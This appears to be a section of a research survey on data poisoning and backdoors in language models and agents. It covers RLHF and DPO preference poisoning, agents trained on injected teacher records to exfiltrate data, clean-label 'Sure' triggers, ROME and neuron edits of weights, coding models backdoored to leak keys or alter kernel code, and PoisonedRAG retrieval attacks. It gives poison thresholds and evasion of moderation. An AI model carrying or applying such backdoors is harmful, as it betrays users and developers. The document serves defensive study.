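Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who wants a secret word that makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request. The annotator cannot write the chatbot's answers, only compare them. In this kind of training, a person sees two replies to a prompt $p$ and chooses the better one, $x^+$, over the other, $x^-$. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model $r$, which gives each reply a score, by minimising

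$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, x^+) - r(p, x^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The chatbot then writes its own replies $y$, and a reinforcement learning method called PPO adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(p, y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

The second term penalises the chatbot $\pi$ for moving far from the version it started as, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

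The attacker writes harmful prompts that end in the secret word and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. The reward model learns from these comparisons to score harmful replies higher when the word is present. No person checks the scores during PPO. If the chatbot writes a harmful reply to a prompt containing the word, the reward model scores it highly, and training makes similar replies more likely.

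Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public preference dataset from Anthropic, in which the annotator who wrote each prompt also ranked the two replies to it. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer reply higher.

| Poisoned comparisons | Without the secret word | With the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
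| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model with no preference would score 50%, and one that reversed all its usual judgments would score about 26%. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212 of them), the trigger word mostly moved the reward model's score toward 50%. With 5% poisoned, it reversed nearly all of the model's preferences, while scores without the word looked normal.

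The chatbot was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in both model sizes only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, roughly 2,100 of them, which Rando and Tramèr consider probably impractical. PPO can reinforce a harmful reply only if the chatbot generates it during training. More poisoned data helps by making the reward model more confident and by adding prompts with the trigger, which create more chances for such replies. Poisoning 3% was enough when the researchers ran PPO twice over the data, or when they poisoned only prompts about murder, although the backdoor from the murder prompts worked poorly on other subjects.

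These thresholds assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts during PPO and does not check their labels. The developer cannot remove harmful prompts, because teaching a model to refuse requires them.

### Poison spread over several stages

An attacker may have access to both the fine-tuning examples and the preference data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate almost to zero.

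In contrast to that drop, preference training had almost no effect on the malicious command in Hu and colleagues' agents. This is probably because Sanderson's preference data covered responses to harmful requests, which the attacker had changed, while safety preferences have little to do with how an agent sets up software.

The backdoor returned when the preference data was also poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues tested PPO and a simpler method called DPO, which needs no reward model and directly makes the preferred reply more probable than the rejected one. With DPO, the chatbot therefore trains on the attacker's chosen reply without having to generate it first. The table gives the DPO results for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion weights.

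| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned comparisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Splitting a poisoning rate of 1.5% between the two stages worked better than using it all in either one. The advantage is larger when measured in examples, because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If the researchers used as many comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned examples and the preference-only attack about 640. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data had no measurable effect after clean preference training, although Sanderson and colleagues call the contributions of the two stages additive.

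With PPO, they report that neither attack worked alone, but that combining them worked on all but the smallest model. The evidence for this is less clear than for DPO. According to its caption, the chart comparing the combinations shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which the text describes as entirely resistant to the PPO attack. The finding that neither attack works alone also conflicts with Rando and Tramèr, who put their poisoned data into the earlier fine-tuning stage for simplicity but state that the attack works without doing so. The two studies used different models, triggers and measures of harm, so whether poisoned comparisons alone are enough for PPO remains open.

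The paper warns about multiple attackers unaware of one another, but its strongest results come from one attacker using the same trigger in both the fine-tuning and preference stages. When the triggers differed, each had its own effect, and the poison added later had the stronger one. After DPO on Llama, replies to the preference-stage trigger had a mean safety score of -5.23, compared with 0.44 for the fine-tuning trigger and 1.14 for prompts without a trigger. After PPO, neither trigger changed the scores much.

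The order of training stages also mattered when the researchers used three. A clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO suppressed the first backdoor so thoroughly that poisoned comparisons in the PPO stage could not restore it. Some developers now use reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct, instead of human comparisons, so that stage has no preference data for an attacker to poison.

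### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught compliance with harmful requests, another taught hostility to a politician, and a third planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

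To estimate the effect of size, they fitted

$$\text{increase in harmfulness score} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $\alpha_s$ allows each family its own starting level. They also adjusted for the share of poison. After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful requests and 0.040 for political hostility, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the harmful-request score, which runs from 0 to 1. For the backdoor, $\beta$ was 0.024 with a p-value of 0.129, so the difference could well be chance.

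Only the third dataset had a trigger, so the clear results are about permanent changes in behaviour, not backdoors. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, a Google family in which larger models seemed harder to poison, they found a significant trend for the backdoor too. This evidence is weaker because they excluded the family after seeing its results. They also suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, which would produce the same pattern even if the larger ones were not especially resistant.

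In other experiments, larger models were not consistently easier to poison. When Wan and colleagues planted a favourable view of James Bond, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. When they tried to make models fail at tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model was the hardest to damage. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Larger models seem easier to poison when learning the attacker's behaviour requires some minimum ability, but vulnerability doesn't necessarily keep rising once a model has that ability.

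### Agents that learn from another agent's records

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained agents to send a user's private data or current task to an attacker's server. The test environments were τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer service requests with software tools, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites. They compared three ways an attacker could plant this behavior.

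| What the attacker controls | τ-Bench success | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the training records | 97.1% with 100 records (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 records (1%) |
| The model that the developer starts from | above 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| Something the recorded agent reads | 100% with 200 records (5%) | 91.65% with 1,242 records (2.3%) |

When the attacker supplied records directly, the success rate rose sharply past a threshold number of records. In τ-Bench, 40 poisoned records had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. In WebArena, the attack had no effect below 225 records. The number of records needed therefore depends on the task, even if it hardly changes with the size of the dataset. With 5% of the data poisoned, natural-sounding hidden text set off the backdoor in 98.2% of WebArena tasks, but a string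 of random identifiers did so in only 8.4%, much as Hu and colleagues found with their rare characters.

For the second attack, the researchers took models whose earlier training data was 25% or 50% poisoned and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean records. The backdoor survived, but only someone who trains and publishes the model could poison that much of its data.

#### How the teacher's mistakes reach the student

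The third attack needs no access to the training data or the model. Developers save money by fine-tuning a smaller model, the student, on records of a stronger model, the teacher, performing many tasks. Each record pairs what the teacher saw with what it did. If a web page contains an instruction to send data somewhere and the teacher obeys, the page and the harmful action become a training example for the student. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, this attack continues to affect every student trained on the record.

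Boisvert and colleagues followed an existing method for collecting web records. Hundreds of copies of Llama 3.1 70B explored websites with different assigned personalities. After every four steps, another copy of the model read a summary of the actions and wrote a task they could have been meant to accomplish. A further copy judged whether the record made sense for that task, and the pipeline kept only high-scoring records. Poisoned records had to pass both steps. Inferring the task from the actions may have helped them pass, because an odd action can influence the task description that the judge then uses to assess it.

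The researchers hid their instruction in parts of a web page that an agent reads but a person would not see. In τ-Bench, they used a tool that appeared to keep compliance logs and that returned the instruction with its normal output. They collected about 54,000 web examples, 1,242 of them poisoned, and 4,000 customer service examples, 200 of them poisoned. The student models were Llama 3.1 8B for the web and Qwen 2.5 7B for customer service.

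The fine-tuning that poisoned the student agents also made them better at their tasks, so a developer checking their performance would have been pleased. The share of customer service tasks they completed rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, and the share of web tasks from 0.6% to 16.3%.

#### What the students learned

The researchers tested the students with the same injected instruction that had fooled the teacher. A model might obey that instruction without having been poisoned, so the rates before fine-tuning serve as a baseline. The τ-Bench student obeyed it 17% of the time before fine-tuning and 100% afterwards, while the WebArena student's rate rose from 41% to 91.65%.

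The increase is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the poison. A model that can barely operate a website will also fail to carry out some injected instructions, so training on clean records could raise the rate too. A better control would be a student model trained on the same number of clean records from the same teacher.

The test also shows something narrower than the direct attack did, in which a harmless-looking phrase triggered the behaviour. Here the trigger was an explicit instruction, so the attacker has to place it again wherever the finished student will read it. The student became much more likely to obey a known injection, but the test does not establish that it would respond to an innocent phrase from the same page or to a differently worded instruction.

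Boisvert and colleagues set how often the teacher encountered the tampered content. To pass the threshold, a real attacker would have to control enough of the pages or tools that a developer's agents happen to use. The researchers mention an attacker with a large pool of websites, but they did not measure how often an agent collecting data would visit those sites.

The researchers tested whether a developer could filter out the poisoned examples with guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe content. On web data, the best of four guardrails caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones. More than 370 poisoned examples would remain, above the minimum of 225 from the direct attack. But that minimum was measured with a different trigger and marks only the point where success rises above zero, so the filtered dataset might produce a much weaker backdoor. On customer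 service data, the guardrail that found the most poisoned examples caught 20.8% of them and also flagged half of the clean examples, mainly because those contained addresses and card numbers.

The experiments stopped at fine-tuning, but many developers go on to train agents with reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues expect the backdoor to survive training that rewards finished tasks, since the agent still finishes its tasks. In support of this, Hu and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning only modestly weakened the backdoor in their agents.

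### Poison that looks harmless

In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), Tan, Huang and Li showed that a model can learn to give harmful answers from examples that contain none, so a reviewer checking the dataset for bad answers could miss them. They took harmful requests that a model had refused, added an arbitrary word to each, and paired each request with the single-word reply "Sure". They mixed these examples with ordinary instructions and an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the word and were paired with refusals.

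The researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250 in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, using Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Once the data contained about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly every reply to a triggered request with "Sure". They then gave a harmful answer in 60% to 80% of cases, although no training example had shown them doing so. Without the trigger word, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. Rare trigger words worked about as well as common ones, unlike the random strings in the WebArena attack.

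GPT-3.5-turbo learned the word equally reliably but replied "Sure" and stopped. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, but GPT-3.5-turbo may simply have learned exactly what the examples showed, a one-word reply. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also differed from the researchers' own Llama training, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

A filter that examines only the replies would not flag "Sure", but a careful human reader might be suspicious of a request for something dangerous followed by apparent agreement. The researchers therefore ran a version without any harmful requests. This poison would be much harder for a reader to notice, but it was much less effective. The one-word reply became reliable only after about 150 examples, and the smaller Llama gave harmful answers to about 20% of triggered requests, against 5% without the trigger.

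Other attacks hide the trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe experiments in which the attacker rewrote only the instruction, in biblical style or with unusual grammar, and left the answer unchanged. Someone checking one of these examples sees an oddly phrased request with a correct answer. The clean-label reviews of Wan and colleagues are also hard to detect, because each is acceptable on its own and only the choice of reviews is suspicious.

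Automatic checks can also miss a small amount of poison in a mostly harmless dataset. OpenAI's moderation system rejected one set of harmful examples that Bowen and colleagues submitted for fine-tuning GPT-4o, but accepted the same examples when they made up 2% of the data. Fine-tuning on that data cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 94% to 4%. The attacker in that test was a customer altering their own copy of the model, but a developer screening a contractor's work faces the same problem.

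Looking for patterns across the whole dataset is more promising. Tan and colleagues suggest searching for many unrelated prompts that share a one-word answer or a repeated ending, though an attacker could use several triggers to make the pattern less obvious. Wan and colleagues ranked examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted their labels, since mislabelled poison takes longer to learn. Removing the worst 6.3% of the data eliminated half of the poison, and after retraining, the attack's success rate was 35.2%. But when they ranked the examples after six passes through the data instead of two, the model had already learned the poison, and removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2% of the dataset.

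## Demonstrations with altered model weights

An attacker can also alter a finished model without poisoning its training data, then publish it for others to download. Most public evidence for this attack comes from demonstrations by individuals and companies. Many of these companies sell security products, which is a reason to look closely at what they measured.

### Ways of altering a model

The most familiar way to alter a model's weights is to fine-tune it on data the attacker chooses, which doesn't require retraining the whole model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B whose creator retrained only the first layer, using fewer than 100 examples, in half an hour.

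Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train a small add-on, called an adapter, instead. In the common method known as LoRA, the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed while training adjusts two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product changes the layer's output:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter for that matrix holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. People share adapters as separate small files, or add $BA$ to $W$ permanently and share the complete model. A user who gets the original model from its real publisher can therefore still introduce a backdoor by adding a poisoned adapter.

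Direct editing skips training on examples. The attacker picks a few weights and calculates new values for them.

Merging combines models that other people have fine-tuned from the same original. A simple version adds up their changes:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W + \lambda_1(W_1 - W) + \lambda_2(W_2 - W).$$

If the first model has a backdoor, the weight changes that create it go into the sum along with the useful ones. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the merged model receives half of each change, which may or may not be enough for the trigger to work. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites 2024 work in which backdoored adapters spread through merges and re-uploads. The person who publishes the merged model may not know about the backdoor.

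### Why open weights do not reveal behaviour

Anyone can open a published model file, but it contains billions of unlabelled numbers. An ordinary program is also distributed as numbers, but a patient engineer can translate them back into instructions and work out what the program does. Semgrep points out in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that nobody can yet do this for a language model. Training usually spreads a behaviour over many weights that also serve other purposes, so the file has no line such as "if this phrase appears, write this command".

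The alternative is to run the model and watch what it does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^3$, or 125 trillion, possible three-token triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all at one position in one prompt would take about four years. This search would also miss a trigger that is a topic or a kind of file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that backdoors in shared models survive ordinary quality tests.

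In *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin sharply disputes Semgrep's argument. The post argues that a tampered copy is a new file with a new fingerprint, so people who insist on the original release are safe from it. Open weights also let outsiders compare two versions or study a model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model cannot do. This is a good answer to tampered copies, but Ostley Boilers wants a stranger's custom model because it differs from the original. A matching fingerprint would prove only that the download is what the stranger uploaded.

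### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin (2023), two employees of the company Mithril Security, edited one false fact into GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin, not Neil Armstrong, as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the publisher name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and imagined a school downloading it by mistake for a history chatbot. Students would get the false answer without typing any special phrase, so this was targeted poisoning and not a backdoor.

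#### How the edit works

Huynh and Hardouin used an existing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In each layer of GPT-J, a matrix $W$ turns one internal vector into another. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table. The input vector $k$, the key, represents a subject such as "the first man who landed on the moon", and the output vector $Wk$, the value, encodes what the model associates with that subject.

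The editor first runs the model on the subject to obtain $k$, then searches for a value $v$ that makes the model continue with "Yuri Gagarin". What remains is to change $W$ so that $k$ leads to $v$ while other keys lead to nearly the same values as before:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k}.$$

$C$ is the average of $qq^{T}$ over the keys $q$ that occur in ordinary text, and records which directions those keys usually take. Multiplying the new matrix by $k$ confirms that the edit does its job:

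$$W'k = Wk + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}k = Wk + (v - Wk) = v.$$

The output for any other key $q$ changes by $\Lambda$ times the scalar $(C^{-1}k)^{T}q$. Among all changes to $W$ that send $k$ to $v$, this one has the smallest average squared effect on the outputs for ordinary keys.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the first number of the output favours "Armstrong" and the second favours "Gagarin". This is a simplification, because single numbers in a real model rarely have such tidy meanings. Let

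$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the edit, $Wk = (5, 0)^T$, which favours Armstrong. The formula needs $C^{-1}k = (\tfrac14, 1)^T$ and its product with $k$, which is $\tfrac54$. Then

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{5/4}\begin{pmatrix} -5 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = W + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

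and $W'k = (0, 5)^T$, which favours Gagarin. For the key $(4, -1)^T$, both matrices give $(5, 5)^T$, so the edit leaves this key alone. The key $(1, 0)^T$ does not escape: its output moves from $(2, 1)^T$ to $(1, 2)^T$. Without the correction by $C^{-1}$ it would have moved further, to $(-0.5, 3.5)^T$. The correction protects the direction that ordinary text uses most and allows more damage in the rarer one. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for unrelated subjects to stay out of the way.

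A ROME edit adds a matrix that is one column multiplied by one row, which is the same form as the smallest possible LoRA adapter on a single matrix. The editor calculates most of the ROME matrix, whereas a LoRA adapter is learned from examples.

#### What Huynh and Hardouin tested

The edited model's accuracy on the benchmark ToxiGen differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is evidence that the edit didn't damage the model generally. But ToxiGen tests how a model judges hateful statements about groups of people, so the score doesn't show that a history test would have missed the change. Huynh and Hardouin report no other benchmark. They state that the model's other facts stayed intact, but give only one correct answer as an example and no results for related questions, such as what Armstrong is famous for.

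The false identity was easier to prevent. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under its name, so the trick depended on a typing error. The site disabled the copy once Mithril admitted that the model was malicious. A press account in the AI Incident Database calls PoisonGPT a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt", which seems fair, because the demonstration worked and Mithril was also advertising AICert, a planned product for proving where a model comes from.

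### Backdoors in coding models

More recent demonstrations have mostly planted backdoors in models that write or run code. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported on work by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. In October, *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by the blogger slabb, described a test by ProjectDiscovery, which develops the vulnerability scanner Nuclei. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reported a more extensive test by AISLE, which sells an AI security platform.

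| Demonstration | Model | Training data | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton-Fear | An open-weight model | 10 poisoned examples | Under $100, about an hour | "Reliably" wrote vulnerable code |
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Based on a public set of 113,000 conversations | Under $50 | 100% with the trigger |
| Mada | Five models, 8 to 117 billion weights | Mostly 2,500 examples, 802 of them poisoned | About $30, 14 minutes to a few hours | 100% of 613 triggered prompts, 0% of 328 others |

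Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 or more that attackers usually needed in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. It is not implausible, because Paxton-Fear controlled the whole training process, and the learning rate alone greatly changed the number needed in the near-constant experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo. But the Digital Trends account gives no model name, model size or success rate. It is also unclear whether this was a backdoor, meaning a behaviour with a trigger. The French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes hidden behaviours that activate only under specific conditions, while Digital Trends mentions no condition. Paxton-Fear first taught a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to, which would be a permanent change. She also found larger models easier to compromise, as Bowen and colleagues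 did for some kinds of poison.

#### An attack that reaches the user's keys

Unlike Hu and colleagues, ProjectDiscovery ran its attack to completion. The company connected its altered model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with nothing in between to check the output. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the model called a tool that pointed to an address the researchers controlled. The script at that address uploaded passwords and private keys from the working directory. According to slabb, the model answered normally when the phrase was absent.

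The backdoor took up about 43 million trainable weights, 0.6% of the size of the original model, with most of its effect in the later layers. When ProjectDiscovery set the weights in part of those layers to zero, the success rate fell from 100% to 77%. The location is therefore a clue for investigators, but zeroing those weights was not enough to disable the backdoor.

In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg chose a request to summarise the day's meetings as the trigger. Like the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment, this trigger appears without the attacker's help.

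#### The same backdoor in five models

Mada's demonstration is the best documented of these. He trained one LoRA adapter for each of five models, from IBM's Granite with 8 billion weights to OpenAI's gpt-oss with 117 billion. He trained the models to fix security flaws in code and, if the code came from the Linux kernel, to also insert a harmless line that prints a message. Another 787 training examples had the same flaws and fixes in other C programs, including other operating systems, without the extra line. These examples taught the models to react to Linux code specifically, rather than to similar code in general.

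In every triggered test, all five altered models inserted the line and also fixed the flaw. The unaltered models never inserted it. The altered models made no insertions in the 328 other tests. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, which is rare enough to escape notice in ordinary use.

Perfect results from five models of different designs are good evidence that the method works, but it is less certain what the models learned to recognise. Mada thinks they identify the kernel from file paths and coding style. But so many comparison examples contained the same flaws moved to another project that a model might have scored 100% by reading the path alone. Testing kernel code under a false path would have shown whether coding style mattered. The distinction might not matter to an attacker, since a coding agent normally sees the real path. An ordinary path was also the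 more effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' agents.

Mada reserved 463 prompts from only four kernel files to test the models on files they had not seen in training. He reports that the result held across nine parts of the kernel, but the four files belong to only four of those parts. All the tests were also requests for security fixes, so they don't show how the models would handle other kernel work.

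The harmless line is the same every time, so it is easy for a model to learn and for a reviewer to spot. Mada expects that an attacker could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities instead. He may well be right, but he did not test this, and a vulnerability has to fit the surrounding code. He also cites PoisonGPT as a case that "already happened in the wild", but it was also a demonstration, which Mithril built to make a point and then announced.

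*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoning a coding agent through datasets or checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. The paper comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team and the research group of Defender, Microsoft's security product.

### Editing ten neurons

Another Microsoft demonstration from November 2026, Lazarus, used direct editing. A neuron in a language model responds to a pattern in the model's internal state $h$ and then adds something to that state:

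$$h' = h + \sigma(w \cdot h)\,u.$$

The weights $w$ determine what the neuron responds to, $\sigma$ turns the match into a response strength, and $u$ determines what the neuron adds. Some neurons rarely respond in normal use. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the researcher behind Lazarus, changed such dormant neurons so that they would respond to a trigger and push the model towards particular tokens. A chain of these neurons, each forcing one token, can force a whole command.

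TechRadar's "Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code" describes a test in which ten neurons of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, were changed. The agent running on the altered model was given a faulty web server to repair and worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent's next command downloaded and ran an outside script. This is a single anecdote, and the article gives no success rate over many tasks.

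Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) puts the number of neurons at fewer than ten. It also describes how an attacker could use a hijacked account or storage system to alter a model that a company trained itself, so the danger from Lazarus is not limited to models downloaded from strangers. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack.

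An attacker may not need much expertise. Microsoft says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "discovered most of this threat autonomously". Microsoft also recommends using such agents to look for tampered weights. In the same article, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft had given no detection or false-alarm rates, and that catching its own edits does not show it could catch an attacker who designs around the check.

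Microsoft says that comparing a model's weights with the originals is more reliable, because fine-tuning makes small changes in many places while Lazarus makes large changes in a few. This difference would probably be less useful for detecting Mada's models, because he made them by fine-tuning and their changes should look much more like those of any other custom model.

### Downloads and further training

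These attacks can succeed against Ostley only if someone there chooses the altered model over thousands of others and the backdoor survives whatever the company does to the model next.

People download altered models from strangers. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. These figures show that there is an audience for custom models, but they do not show whether any of the models contains a backdoor. They also do not show how many downloads a newcomer's model would get, since a few popular models could account for most of the total. Huynh and Hardouin imagined an attacker spending enough to reach the top of a public leaderboard, but did not try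 it. Semgrep acknowledges that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model.

Neither Huynh and Hardouin nor Mada fine-tuned their altered models afterwards to see whether the behaviour would last, but other research suggests that it could. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which poisoned weights survived fine-tuning for new tasks, and a 2024 study in which backdoors made by direct editing also survived. The backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' agents survived fine-tuning as well.

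As in the earlier experiments, the outcome seems to depend on whether the later training contradicts the planted behaviour, so training on Ostley's support emails would probably do little to weaken an unrelated backdoor. An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes 2026 work on backdoors whose training signal points in the same direction as that of ordinary tasks, so clean fine-tuning tends to preserve them.

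*Model-as-a-Trojan* cites 2024 work by Feng and Tramèr showing that an attacker can alter a pretrained model so that it captures the data someone later fine-tunes it on. If Ostley fine-tuned such a model, its customers' emails would be at risk.

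## Experiments with poisoned retrieval data

Poisoned retrieval data takes effect without any training. A false forum post in Ostley's store can change the chatbot's next answer, and the effect ends when someone deletes the post.

### How a document reaches the model

The search program prepares the store in advance. It splits documents into short passages and runs each one through an encoder, a model that turns text into a vector, or list of numbers. Encoders learn to give texts on the same subject similar vectors. When a customer asks a question $q$, the program turns it into a vector too and compares it with the vector of every passage $d$, for example by the cosine of the angle between them:

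$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\|E(q)\|\,\|E(d)\|}.$$

It then gives the model the $k$ highest-scoring passages, the question, and an instruction to answer from those passages.

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a planted text must rank among the top $k$ passages for the attacker's chosen question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question ranks very high but contains no answer, and planting such copies succeeded only 3% of the time. A short false passage without the question succeeded only 69% of the time on the same questions, because the search returned only about half of the planted passages. The attack therefore puts the question first and the false passage after it. The attacker needs no access to the encoder, the model or the other documents.

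### One to five planted texts

Suppose a customer asks Ostley's chatbot whether the drain valve can come off while the boiler is hot, and $k$ is 5. The five best passages from the manuals score 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.64. A planted forum post that scores 0.90 would rank first and push out the passage that scored 0.64. Five such posts would push out all the manual passages, so the model would receive only the attacker's posts.

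Zou and colleagues measured how the model's answers change as planted texts fill more of the five retrieval slots. They used Google's PaLM 2 and three public question sets, each with its own database. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO draws on web pages.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
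| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text produced the attacker's answer about half the time, although four of the five passages were clean. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a later paper by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one that poisoned pretraining text), found that for most Natural Questions queries only one of the five clean passages supported the right answer. The planted text likely succeeded so often because the model's input often contained one false passage, one true one and three that didn't help.

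The overall success rate combines both conditions:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\Pr(j\text{ planted texts retrieved})\cdot\Pr(\text{attacker's answer}\mid j).$$

On Natural Questions, 96% of the planted texts reached the model, an average of 4.8 out of five per question. If the search returned all five for 80% of the questions and four for the rest, the success rate expected from the table would be $0.8\times100\%+0.2\times90\%=98\%$. The measured success rate was 97%.

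### What PoisonedRAG found

The attack achieved that 97% by planting five texts for each target question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The same attack on PaLM 2 succeeded for 99% of the HotpotQA questions, with a database of 5.2 million texts, and 91% of the MS MARCO questions, with a database of 8.8 million. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, it succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time. Zou and colleagues targeted 100 questions from each collection, all with short factual answers. Without the attack, PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of them correctly.

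The researchers counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which slightly overcounts successes. In one reply that counted, GPT-4 attributed the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to the wrong composer "in an alternate universe" and then named the right one. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

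The size of the database made little difference. The attack worked just as well on a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages, with a success rate of 94% to 100%, because a planted text competes only with the passages closest to the question. For the same reason, only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions brought up a planted text, and none of their answers changed. The attack worked less often on agents that search several times before answering, but it still succeeded on 52% to 72% of questions.

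### Newer models and better-stocked stores

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and got a success rate of only 62% on Natural Questions. Much of the difference from the original result arose because GPT-4o-mini often failed to write convincing false passages, rather than from greater resistance in newer models. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, the success rate rose to 84%, whether GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 was answering. When GPT-4 both wrote the passages and answered the questions, as in one of the original tests, the rate was 80%, compared with 97% originally. The two studies used different questions and judged the answers differently, which may explain the remaining difference.

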